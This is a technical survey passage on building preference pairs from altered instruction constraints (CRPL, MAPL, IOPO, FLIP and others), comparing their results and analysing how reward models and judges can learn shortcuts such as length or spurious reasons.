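Sorting responses requires a reliable verifier. DeepSeek writes a short Python function for each constraint, along with six test cases. Li and colleagues keep a function only if it runs and gets more than 80% of the cases right, which means at least five of the six. A response counts as satisfying an instruction only if it passes every function:

$$a(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} v_i(y),$$

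where $v_i(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ passes the function for constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise. A poem that passes the functions for the title and the length but has a comma gets $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$.

The test cases come from a model too. If DeepSeek gets a constraint wrong, for example by counting lines instead of sentences, it may make the same mistake in both the function and the tests.

To measure reliability, Li and colleagues collected one response to each of 108 instructions from IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built this benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* from 25 types of constraint, such as "write in more than 400 words". According to IFEval's official checks, 81 responses followed their instructions and 27 did not. Li and colleagues compared three methods for reproducing these verdicts, and used each to build training data for a policy.

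| Verifier | Correct responses accepted (of 81) | Wrong responses accepted (of 27) | IFEval after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One function per constraint | 66 | 0 | 85.4 |
| One function per instruction | 47 | 0 | 84.0 |
| Language model as judge | 52 | 4 | 80.8 |

CRPL's functions produced no false positives, which is encouraging, but the test included only 27 wrong responses. A verifier that accepted 10% of wrong responses would still have a 6% chance of rejecting all 27. Using a single function per instruction produced no false positives either, so the benefit of splitting the constraints was that fewer good responses were rejected.

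Wrongly failing a good response can mislabel a pair as well as waste the response. A response is rejected in a pair because it passed the checks for one instruction and failed those for the other. If the failure was a mistake, both responses are acceptable and the pair is a tie with a false label, so labels can be wrong even when the checks produce no false positives. Of the 42 responses that CRPL's functions failed, 15 (36%) had actually followed the instruction. The share is probably lower among rejected training responses, since these must also pass every function for the other instruction.

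### What CRPL achieved

Li and colleagues trained policies on 12,000 pairs. The original instructions came either from IFEval or from the training set of IFBench, a newer benchmark with 58 types of constraint. For IFEval, they trained on 433 instructions and kept the other 108 for testing. AutoIF was the strongest of the earlier methods they compared on Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. It has a language model write both the instructions and the code for checking responses. The table gives the percentage of instructions that the Qwen2.5-7B policy followed completely. The average also includes the percentage of individual constraints satisfied on each test.

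| Training (DPO) | IFEval | IFBench | Altered instructions | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| From Complex to Simple | 74.1 | 27.6 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 43.5 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| CRPL, IFEval instructions | 90.7 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 62.4 |
| CRPL, IFBench instructions | 82.2 | 34.9 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 60.9 |

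CRPL raised the average from 52.8 to 62.4, a much larger gain than AutoIF's, but much of it comes from tests that resemble the training data. With IFEval instructions, CRPL gained 19.5 points on IFEval and 5.5 on IFBench. The held-out IFEval instructions use the same 25 types of constraint as the training instructions, and Li and colleagues made the altered test instructions with CRPL's procedure. Excluding those two tests, the average is 41.2 without training, 44.7 with AutoIF and 46.0 with CRPL, which reduces CRPL's lead over AutoIF from 6.9 points to 1.3.

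Some of the improvement still transfers. Training on IFBench instructions raised the IFEval score by 11 points, and both versions of CRPL improved the FollowBench score, where GPT-4o-mini judges constraints that programs can't check. AutoIF hardly improved the policy on the altered instructions. A policy that has learned to write short poems when the maximum is 12 sentences doesn't necessarily adapt when 12 becomes the minimum, and CRPL seems to help with that.

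DeepSeek generated the responses in these experiments, so the policy may have learned from a stronger model's responses as well as from the labels. Rejection sampling is a partial control, because it also used DeepSeek for the chosen responses and averaged only 53.4. But its rejected responses came from the policy, so the two responses in each pair also came from different models.

The better control is a version of CRPL in which the policy writes the responses itself. With IFEval instructions, this raised the average to 57.5, about half the gain. Two other methods without a stronger writer, UltraIF and SPAR, scored below the untrained policy, at 49.5 and 49.9. DeepSeek still altered the instructions and wrote the checking functions for this version of CRPL, so it isn't self-improvement in the way MuSC is.

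Llama-3.1-8B improved by a similar amount, from 55.3 to 64.6 when trained on IFEval instructions, compared with 60.7 for AutoIF. Stronger starting models had less room to improve. Qwen3-8B already scored 89.4 on IFEval, and training on IFEval instructions lowered that score to 89.1 but raised its IFBench score from 25.6 to 29.6.

Li and colleagues trained only policies. The pairs have the right form for training a reward model, but nobody has shown what a reward model would learn from them. The method also covers only constraints that code can check, so a poem that met the sentence limit with one-word sentences would pass. None of the tests measured whether people liked the responses.

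### Do disjoint pairs help or harm?

MuSC and CRPL seem to disagree about disjoint instructions. In Huang and colleagues' MuSC experiments, dropping constraints gave better training data than negating them or substituting unrelated ones. Li and colleagues, on the other hand, lost the most when they took the disjoint pairs out of CRPL:

| Relation removed from the training data | IFEval |
|---|---:|
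| None | 90.7 |
| Stricter | 85.9 |
| Looser | 84.7 |
| Partial overlap | 84.3 |
| Disjoint | 82.9 |

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues trained on one kind of alteration at a time, while Li and colleagues removed one kind from a mixture of four. Disjoint pairs could be the worst kind to use alone and still add the most to a mixture, if the model learns something from them that it doesn't learn from the others. CRPL also has no direct equivalent of dropping a constraint, since its looser instructions relax a limit but don't remove it.

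The ranking in CRPL's ablation is weak evidence too. Removing stricter instructions and removing disjoint ones gave results 3 points apart, or about three of the 108 test instructions. Li and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the pairs they removed. If they didn't, part of each loss may come from having less data. Removing disjoint instructions could also remove more data, because each can supply two kinds of pair, while a stricter or looser instruction supplies one.

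The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper lists the same prompt for making looser and disjoint instructions as for making stricter ones, including the requirement that the new acceptable set lie inside the old one. This is probably a copying mistake. But if they used these prompts, many of their "disjoint" instructions were just stricter ones, and the ablation would provide little evidence about disjointness.

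If the disagreement is real, several differences between the designs could explain it. *Reverse Preference Optimization*, by Huang and colleagues (a different group from MuSC's), helps to distinguish between these explanations because it also negates constraints and gets good results.

| | MuSC with negation | CRPL | Reverse Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | The policy | DeepSeek, in the ablation | The policy |
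| When the constraint changes | Before the rejected response exists | Before the second response exists | After both responses exist |
| Mirrored pairs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check on each constraint | None | A program | A language model |
| Tests | CFBench and AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | IFEval, checked by programs | SysBench and Multi-IF |

**Mirrored pairs.** In MuSC, every pair uses the original instruction. If negation turns "at most 12 sentences" into "more than 12 sentences", the rejected poem is always the long one, and the policy can reduce its loss by writing shorter poems regardless of the instruction. CRPL also stores the same two poems with the altered instruction and swaps their labels. Reverse Preference Optimization makes two pairs as well. For each response, it takes the original instruction, reverses the constraints that the response violates, and labels that response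 as chosen.

Huang and colleagues blame MuSC's results on rejected responses that were too far from the chosen ones. Their constraints include soft ones such as "write for children", and reversing that one changes nearly every sentence. CRPL alters one hard constraint and checks that the others still hold, so the responses in its disjoint pairs may be closer together. In Reverse Preference Optimization, the policy writes the responses before any constraint is negated, so the negation can't affect them.

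A greater distance between the two responses isn't always worse, however. Huang and colleagues trained on three sets of 5,000 reversed pairs, grouped by how many constraints the two responses differed on. The policy fully followed 67.7% of the SysBench instructions when the responses differed on one constraint, 70.3% when they differed on two, and 69.9% when they differed on three or more. They suggest that one mistake by the judge model can spoil a pair that differs on a single constraint, but rarely one that differs on several. The MuSC explanation is also about how much text the responses share, which is different from how many constraints they differ on.

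CRPL's ablation used only IFEval, which measures whether responses obey hard constraints and nothing else. In MuSC, negation still improved LLaMA-3-8B on CFBench but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general requests. Disjoint pairs could therefore improve obedience at the expense of general quality, and CRPL's ablation would not have detected this.

Mirrored pairs seem the most likely explanation, because both methods that benefited from disjoint instructions have them and MuSC doesn't. To test this, a developer could have one policy write all the responses, build equally many pairs by dropping, relaxing and contradicting the same constraints, and train on the contradicted constraints with and without mirrored pairs. If the mirrored pairs matter most, contradiction should do well only with them. If the distance between the texts in a pair matters more, contradiction should catch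 up with dropping once the developer selects pairs with equally similar texts. The test would need to include general requests as well as hard constraints. It would also need several training runs, since the existing results differ by only a few points.

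## Comparing two instructions for one fixed response

Every preference pair so far has had one instruction and two responses. A developer can also keep one response and compare how well it fits two instructions. For example, a cat poem without commas satisfies "write a cat poem with no commas" and violates "write a cat poem with at least three commas", so a reward model should score it higher under the first instruction.

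Both sides of this comparison contain the same poem, so length, style and quality are identical. In an ordinary pair, a reward model can often pick the chosen response without using the instruction. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human preferences from the OpenAssistant dataset. They replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. One model picked the human-preferred response 63.9% of the time with the right prompts, 64.1% with empty ones and 64.4% with random ones. Across the six models, at least 85% of the preferences stayed the same after the replacement.

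A reward model that ignores the instruction gives the cat poem the same score under both instructions, so its loss on the fixed-response comparison stays at 0.69. A model can lower this loss only if its scores depend on the instruction. The benchmark Contrast Instructions uses the same kind of comparison to test reward models, not train them.

### What the comparison adds to the mathematics

Any reward can be written as a sum of three parts:

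$$r(x,y) = c(x) + d(y) + m(x,y).$$

Here $c$ depends only on the instruction, $d$ depends only on the response, and $m$ depends on how the two match. For an ordinary pair, the Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = d(y_c) - d(y_r) + m(x,y_c) - m(x,y_r).$$

The term $c(x)$ has dropped out. This is why Rafailov and colleagues could shift the reward by any amount per instruction without changing a single preference probability. For one response and two instructions, the difference is

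$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = c(x_1) - c(x_2) + m(x_1,y) - m(x_2,y).$$

Now $d(y)$ drops out and $c$ stays. If a developer adds 1 to the score of every response to $x_1$, the loss on ordinary pairs doesn't change, but this difference grows by 1. Fixed-response comparisons therefore remove the freedom to shift each instruction's scores separately.

If comparisons linked all instructions and responses, directly or indirectly, only one constant for the whole model would remain free. Ratings of chat models from users' votes also have one free constant, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fixes by making the ratings sum to zero. But in the methods below, developers compare an instruction only with variants of itself. No comparison links cat poems to essays, so their scores still aren't comparable.

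Implied labels also give less information than votes, because they determine the order of two scores but not the distance between them. Voters disagree, and the share of votes for each chat model determines how far apart the ratings should be. For a given pair, an implied label always favors the same instruction, so a larger gap always lowers the loss, and the final size of the gap depends on when training stops.

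People prefer one response to another, but hardly anyone has a preference between two instructions for the same finished poem. If the poem satisfies only one of the instructions, a higher score for that instruction can simply mean that the poem complies with it. If the poem satisfies both, the sets of responses that satisfy each instruction don't determine which instruction should score higher.

Another possible meaning is how likely the response is to have been written for the instruction. Suppose, as before, that 80% of cat poems written under a ban on commas have none, compared with 30% of other cat poems. If the poems don't otherwise differ, a comma-free poem is about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as likely under the ban as without it. But the poem would serve someone who asked for any cat poem just as well, so this meaning has little to do with quality.

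Training a policy doesn't require scores that are comparable across instructions, because adding a constant to the score of every response to an instruction doesn't change which response is best. Improving the policy requires a better $m$, but a reward model could lower its loss through $c$ instead, by giving lower scores to all instructions with certain constraints regardless of whether the response satisfies them.

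### Length limits: LIFT and response-conditioned comparisons

LIFT (Yuan et al., 2024) trains models to obey length limits. It adds a limit to the instruction of an existing preference pair and reverses the label if only the preferred response exceeds the limit. Suppose a person preferred a 180-word explanation of why cats purr to a 120-word one. Under "150 words or less", the 120-word explanation becomes the chosen response. That label is right if the limit is absolute, but it overrides the person's judgement of everything else about the two explanations.

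Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning*, blame these inversions for the loss of quality in models trained this way. Inversion is probably not the whole explanation. Cai and colleagues tested several versions of LIFT with both maximum and minimum lengths, including one that never reversed a label. The reward models became better at judging length than models trained on the human pairs alone, but worse at judging quality. During training, accuracy on length rose quickly, while accuracy on quality rose and then fell.

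Their alternative, the *response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model*, puts two instructions and one response into the usual formula. They make two comparisons from each human pair and train on these together with the original pairs:

| Response | Added limit | Instruction that should get the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 180 words | At most 150 words, which it violates | The one without the limit |
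| Rejected, 120 words | At most 150 words, which it satisfies | The one with the limit |

Implication supports the label in the top row because the 180-word explanation satisfies the looser instruction but not the stricter one, which has the limit. Implication doesn't support the label in the bottom row, because an explanation that satisfies the stricter instruction also satisfies the looser one.

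The bottom row is still needed to balance the top row. When Cai and colleagues left it out, the reward model scored responses lower whenever the instruction had a length limit, even if they obeyed it, which is the shortcut through $c$. Leaving out the top row also produced a bias. With either row alone, reward models picked the response of the right length only 33% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Holding the response fixed therefore rules out shortcuts based on the response but allows new ones based on the instruction.

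The method worked well with both rows. To test judgements of quality, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the rejected response was longer in one version and shorter in the other. The six reward models trained on human pairs alone were right 54% to 61% of the time. Those trained with ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality, were right 56% to 68% of the time. Those trained with the added comparisons were right 70% to 73% of the time.

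Policies improved too, though less consistently. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and had a model judge compare its responses with those of the model before this training. The trained model won 64.3% of these comparisons when trained with their method and 42.5% when trained with ordinary DPO. In reinforcement learning with a smaller policy, their better reward model raised the win rate against the starting model from 40.3% to 49.3%, still below 50%, and cut the average response length by more than half.

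### MAPL: writing constraints to fit a response

Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning (MAPL), from an overlapping team, extends the idea to several constraints at once. Sun and colleagues start with English prompts from OpenAssistant and take the two responses that people ranked highest, with the better one as chosen. They then use small programs to write constraints that these responses are known to satisfy or violate, rather than generating new responses.

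One of these programs fills in the number $N$ in "Your response should contain at least $N$ words". For the two explanations of purring, the possible values are:

| Required result | Possible $N$ |
|---|---|
| The 180-word explanation satisfies the constraint | 0 to 180 |
| The 180-word explanation violates it | 181 or more |
| The 180-word explanation satisfies it and the 120-word one violates it | 121 to 180 |
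| The 180-word explanation violates it and the 120-word one satisfies it | None |

In the last case the program returns nothing, so a different one, such as a program for maximum length, has to supply the constraint. For the second row, the paper's sample code also allows $N = 180$, which is a small mistake because the explanation satisfies that constraint. If the code used for training has the same mistake, a few labels are wrong.

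**Comparing two instructions.** MAPL uses several programs to add constraints to the same prompt in two different ways, which gives two instructions for one response. It labels the comparison in two cases:

- The response satisfies all the added constraints in one instruction and violates at least one in the other.
- The response violates all the added constraints in one instruction and satisfies at least one in the other.

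In both cases the preferred instruction is the one the response fits better. Sun and colleagues discard everything else as undeterminable, such as a response that satisfies two of three constraints in one instruction and one of three in the other. MAPL's rule is more cautious than dominance. With three constraints, it orders 13 pairs of patterns, while dominance orders 19. For example, it discards the pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), although the first pattern is at least as good on every constraint.

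Because both instructions contain added constraints, a reward model can't succeed by giving lower scores to constrained instructions. But an "at least $N$ words" constraint that the response satisfies always has a smaller $N$ than one it violates, so the model could still learn to give higher scores when $N$ is small, regardless of the response's length.

**Comparing a preference before and after adding constraints.** MAPL's other objective uses both responses. If the chosen response satisfies all the added constraints and the rejected one violates at least one, the preference for the chosen response should become stronger. If the chosen response violates all of them and the rejected one satisfies at least one, the preference should become weaker. MAPL again discards the remaining cases.

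Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference is the gap between two scores. With $x$ for the original instruction and $x'$ for the one with constraints that favour the chosen response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\big[r(x',y_c) - r(x',y_r)\big] - \big[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the 180-word explanation scores 1 higher than the 120-word one, and 2.5 higher after MAPL adds "at least 150 words" to the instruction. The gap has grown by 1.5, and the loss is 0.20.

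When a constraint favours the rejected response, the two brackets swap. Suppose that adding "at most 150 words" shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.4. The change of 0.6 is in the right direction and gives a loss of 0.44, even though the reward model still prefers the explanation that is too long. LIFT would have made the shorter explanation the chosen response. MAPL avoids overruling the human preference, but it doesn't determine when breaking a limit should outweigh better content.

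$c$ and $d$ drop out of this loss, leaving only $m$. A reward model can't lower the loss by giving higher scores to long responses in general or to instructions with a small $N$. The loss therefore complements the fixed-response comparisons, where $c$ remains.

Neither of MAPL's two new comparisons needs a human ranking. A fixed-response comparison uses only one response. In the before-and-after comparison, a constraint that only one response satisfies should shift the scores towards that response, whichever one people preferred. Only the ordinary loss on the original pairs, which MAPL adds to the losses for the two new comparisons, depends on the ranking. If a developer used only unranked responses, the reward model would have no human labels from which to learn about quality.

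### What MAPL achieved

Sun and colleagues compared MAPL with training on the original human pairs, with LIFT extended to several constraints, and with training on the MuSC data. They built the constraint test by adding constraints to held-out pairs. In the table, "human pairs" is accuracy on held-out human preferences. The IFEval columns give the percentage of instructions that a policy trained with DPO followed completely.

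| Training | Constraint test, Qwen2-7B | Human pairs, Qwen2-7B | IFEval, Qwen2-7B | Constraint test, Llama-3.1-8B | Human pairs, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original pairs | 68.8 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 63.8 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| Extended LIFT | 81.7 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 82.9 | 61.7 | 70.4 |
| MuSC data | 72.5 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 75.3 | 60.3 | 64.9 |
| MAPL | 94.3 | 63.9 | 57.5 | 94.3 | 63.3 | 71.5 |

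MAPL's reward models were much better at judging constraints and no worse, though not much better, at predicting human preferences. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 360 human preference pairs. If so, the 2-point gain for Qwen2-7B is only seven pairs.

The policies gained less, and extended LIFT scored within about a point of MAPL on IFEval for both models in the table. The two methods differed more clearly in general quality. On MT-Bench, where a model rates answers to varied questions out of ten, extended LIFT lowered the Qwen2-7B score from 7.26 to 6.99, while MAPL left it almost unchanged at 7.22. The Llama scores showed the same pattern.

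The table omits the models' scores before further training, which makes every method in it look better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, report those IFEval scores as 51.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 74.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two evaluations are comparable, DPO on the original OpenAssistant pairs made both models worse at following instructions, and MAPL more than made up the loss for Qwen but only part of it for Llama.

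Most of MAPL's gain came from the fixed-response comparisons. With these alone, Qwen2-7B reached 56.3 on IFEval, compared with 54.0 for the before-and-after comparisons alone and 57.5 for both together. The method covers only constraints that a program can check, and nobody has tested whether training with it also helps models follow soft ones.

### IOPO: instructions and responses together

*Input-output preference optimisation* (IOPO) trains a policy on two instructions at a time. Zhang and colleagues take instructions $x_1$ and $x_2$ that differ in a few constraints, with a response $y_1$ written for $x_1$ and a response $y_2$ written for $x_2$. Each response should fit its own instruction better than the other one. The method adds up the scores of the matched combinations, subtracts those of the mismatched ones, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula:

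$$P = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big).$$

This is algebraically the same as MAPL's before-and-after comparison, so $c$ and $d$ drop out here too. IOPO therefore compares instructions but still leaves each instruction's scores free to shift.

This cancellation is useful for DPO, whose derivation includes a hard-to-compute term that depends on the instruction. The term doesn't cancel when a developer compares two instructions for one response, but it does in IOPO's sum. The DPO versions of MAPL and of Cai and colleagues' method instead avoid the problem by using the joint probability of the instruction and the response, for which the term is a single constant.

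IOPO can also make fuller use of implication than ordinary pairs can. Suppose $x_1$ asks for a cat poem without commas and $x_2$ asks for any cat poem, while $y_1$ is a cat poem without commas and $y_2$ is one with commas. Both matched combinations, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, are acceptable. Of the mismatched combinations, $(x_2, y_1)$ is acceptable but $(x_1, y_2)$ is not. The matched side is preferred because it has two acceptable combinations and the mismatched side has only one, even though $x_2$ alone couldn't have ranked the poems.

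Zhang and colleagues built about 119,000 training instructions averaging 4.4 constraints each. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to write and score the responses. They also trained policies with only one direction of comparison, using the same four combinations. CFBench scores are the percentage of instructions followed completely.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen2-7B | CFBench, Qwen2-7B | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | CFBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
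|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 51.6 | 39.1 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.7 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 48.1 |
| Comparing responses only | 56.7 | 46.8 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| Comparing instructions only | 55.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 48.6 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 47.0 | 78.2 | 49.9 |

The row for comparing responses only is DPO on mirrored pairs. These pairs account for nearly all of IOPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on IFEval for Llama, and a little over half for Qwen2-7B. The data for ordinary DPO may differ in other ways, so mirroring may not explain the whole gain, but the results fit the earlier evidence from CRPL that it helps. Comparing instructions only was about as effective as comparing responses only, and combining the two was best.

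The combination takes more memory and training time because each step processes four instruction–response pairs. IOPO needed about twice as much memory as DPO and 34 hours of training instead of 26. Huang and colleagues, who proposed Reverse Preference Optimization, object that it also needs two responses that follow their instructions perfectly. If the poem that should have no commas contains one, the matched pairing is no longer better than the mismatched one.

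### FLIP: inferring the instruction

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) also derives a reward from a response, but without preference pairs. Its method, FLIP, gives a language model only the response and prompts it to infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one. FLIP needs no further training, reference answer or list of criteria.

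The similarity measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred words that appear in the real instruction with the share of real words that appear in the inferred one. Suppose the real instruction is "Write a cat poem with no commas" and the model infers "Write a poem about a cat". The two share four words, out of six inferred and seven real ones, which gives $2 \times 4/(6+7) = 0.62$. If the model had instead inferred "Write a poem about a dog" from a dog poem, the score would have been 0.46.

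This example also shows a weakness in FLIP. A lack of commas is poor evidence that the instruction banned them, so the model would probably infer "Write a poem about a cat" whether or not the poem had commas, and FLIP would give both poems the same reward.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench2, where the reward model picks the best of four responses and random guessing scores 25%. They compared FLIP with using the same models as judges. The table shows averages over the 13 models and, for judging, the best of three methods on each part.

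| Part of RewardBench2 | Best judging method | FLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staying on topic | 27.3 | 59.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 79.6% over the judges, but those judges mostly did worse than guessing. FLIP was clearly useful only for detecting responses that went off topic, where small models using it did about as well as large commercial models used as judges. On precise instructions, the part closest to the hard constraints in this field, none of the 13 models scored above 25%.

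FLIP also depends on the response containing enough information to reconstruct the instruction. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left out two other parts of the benchmark, one with single-word answers and one where the right response is to refuse an unsafe request.

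## What reward models learn from these pairs

A reward model learns to give higher scores to responses with the features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. When a developer builds the pairs from implication, the distinguishing feature should be whether the response meets the stricter instruction's added constraint. But a response written for the stricter instruction may also be longer, plainer or more formal, and the model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss just as well by rewarding any of these differences.

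### An example with three weights

Suppose a reward model adds up three features of a response:

$$r = w_1 c + w_2 \ell + w_3 f.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the response satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words, and $f$ is 1 if its facts are right and 0 if they are wrong. In every training pair, only the chosen response satisfies the constraint, and it is also 100 words longer. The two responses are equally accurate. The gap between their scores is then

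$$w_1(1-0) + w_2 \cdot 1 + w_3 \cdot 0 = w_1 + w_2,$$

so the loss depends only on the sum of the first two weights. Weights of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.13, and so do weights of 0 and 2, although the first reward model ignores length and the second ignores the constraint.

The loss has the same gradient for both weights, so if they start at zero, they stay equal throughout training. With steps of size 1, both are 0.5 after the first step and 0.77 after the second. A 100-word response that satisfies the constraint scores $w_1 + w_2$, and a 200-word response that violates it scores $2w_2$, which is the same. A 300-word response that violates the constraint scores higher than the 100-word response that satisfies it. Yet this reward model correctly ranks every training pair and every held-out pair built in the same way.

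The third weight stays at zero because accuracy never differs within a pair. A compliant response full of invented facts therefore scores the same as an accurate one of the same length.

A reward model has a *blind spot* when people care about some kind of difference between responses but the model ignores it or scores it the wrong way round. Training can produce a blind spot when the pairs contain *confounded features*, which always change together, as compliance and length do here, or *features that never vary* within a pair, such as accuracy. Collecting more pairs of the same kind fixes neither problem.

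Even a few exceptions reduce confounding. Suppose the compliant response is 100 words shorter in one pair out of ten, so the gap in those pairs is $w_1 - w_2$. After one step, the constraint's weight is 0.5 and the length weight is 0.4. Later, the updates to the length weight cancel out when $0.9e^{-w_2} = 0.1e^{w_2}$, which gives $w_2 \approx 1.1$, while $w_1$ keeps growing. If the compliant response is shorter in half of the pairs, as in CRPL's mirrored pairs, the length weight stays at zero.

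A real reward model starts from a trained language model, so its features aren't this separate and its weights don't start at zero. Equal credit also depends on how each feature is scaled. If the model measured length in units of 50 words, the length weight would grow twice as fast and act on a difference twice as large, so length would account for four fifths of the gap. The split therefore depends heavily on how strongly the language model already represents each feature. It probably picks up length more easily than whether every sentence starts with the letter g.

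### Traces of how the pairs were made

Human-labelled pairs have confounded features too, and Cai and colleagues' reward models performed almost as well without the right prompt. Constructed pairs can also contain traces of how they were made. A model asked to write a poem without commas might begin with "Here is a poem without commas:", and a reward model could then learn to reward that announcement.

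The dataset Code-Preference-Pairs guards against a similar leak. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset's builders inserted bugs into working programs, paired each correct program with its broken version, and then removed surface traces such as comments about the error. A reward model could have used those comments to identify the broken program without understanding any code. The builders could remove only the traces they thought of, so a reward model might still learn to spot lines that look edited.

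### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most reward models output only a number, so it is hard to see which difference between two responses they relied on. A *generative reward model* is a judge that writes out its reasons before it picks a response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these reasons with reference reasons for the same pairs in *R-Align*. They call a verdict *spuriously correct* if it picks the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, someone's presentation went badly, and the judge picks a sympathetic reply only because it has bullet points.

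On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B picked the human-preferred response in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs. However, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but on their tests the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. A judge's accuracy on pairs was thus a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it performed.

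Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping teams, examine how training affects the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts. In both, a judge first learned to imitate a larger model's structured evaluations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it either for correct verdicts alone or for sound reasons as well.

The *RIGHTDIFF* judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, applies them and gives a verdict. Its reward is

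$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}},$$

where the first factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and the second measures how much of a reference list of reasons the judge found. A right verdict without the right reasons therefore earns nothing. Only a limited number of the judge's claims count. Without this limit, the judge's list grew from 3.3 differences per pair to 8.1, as it tried to cover the reference list by sheer volume.

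*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria and decides which response does better on each one. A second model receives the two responses and a single criterion, but not the judge's final verdict. Training rewards the judge for agreeing with this second model, and also uses reference criteria as a guide. The table shows both judges' results on HelpSteer3, in per cent.

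| Training | Right verdicts, RIGHTDIFF | Spurious share of these | Right verdicts, STEP-GRM | Right on single criteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 74.5 | 10.8 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 75.1 | 22.5 | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 77.7 | 4.6 | 76.7 | 65.8 |

In both papers, rewarding only the verdict improved the verdicts slightly but made the reasons worse. This fits the linear example, where the label determines the sum of the weights but not how that sum is divided among them.

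A judge's written reasons may not drive its verdict, and other language models prepared the references and did the grading. RM-Bench, which tests whether a polished style can mislead a reward model, provides a check that doesn't depend on the reasons. The RIGHTDIFF judge's accuracy on it fell from 73.5% to 71.8% when training rewarded only its verdicts, and rose to 76.1% with the full reward. The training data mixed human-labelled and constructed pairs, so these problems aren't specific to implied labels.

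Implied labels may have an advantage here, because how the pair was built already supplies the reason for the label. If a developer drops "no commas" to produce the rejected poem, the right reason is the commas. The developer could then reward a judge for naming them, without needing a larger model to write a reference reason. All three papers instead used a language model to write or organise the reference reasons.

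A judge that gives better reasons doesn't necessarily train a policy to handle constraints better. Lai and colleagues trained policies with two kinds of judge, one that had learned from verdicts alone and one that had also learned from reasons. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policies' average score over eight tests rose from 53.9 before training to 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 with the other. But on IFBench, the only one of the eight that tests hard constraints, both policies' scores fell slightly, from 32.0 to 31.6. With an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on reasons, the IFBench score fell to 26.9.

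### Adding pairs that remove the shortcut

The linear example suggests adding pairs that separate the confounded features. *Crome* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*) does this without requiring the developer to know what the shortcuts are. It adds two kinds of pairs to UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

For the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The direction of the rewrite determines which answer is labeled as better. These pairs add variation in qualities that may differ little within the original pairs, but only in qualities Gemini lists.

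The second kind is the *neutral pair*. It puts two existing answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. With $\Delta$ for the gap between their scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 in either direction.

If a developer reuses two cat poems as responses to "explain how tides work", neither answers the instruction, so any difference between their rewards comes mostly from features of the poems themselves, such as length. In the linear example, that difference would be $w_2$. With equal numbers of ordinary and neutral pairs, the length weight would rise at first and then fall back towards zero, while the constraint's weight kept growing. In the earlier split of the reward into $c(x) + d(y) + m(x,y)$, neutral pairs reduce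 differences in $d$, the part that depends only on the response.

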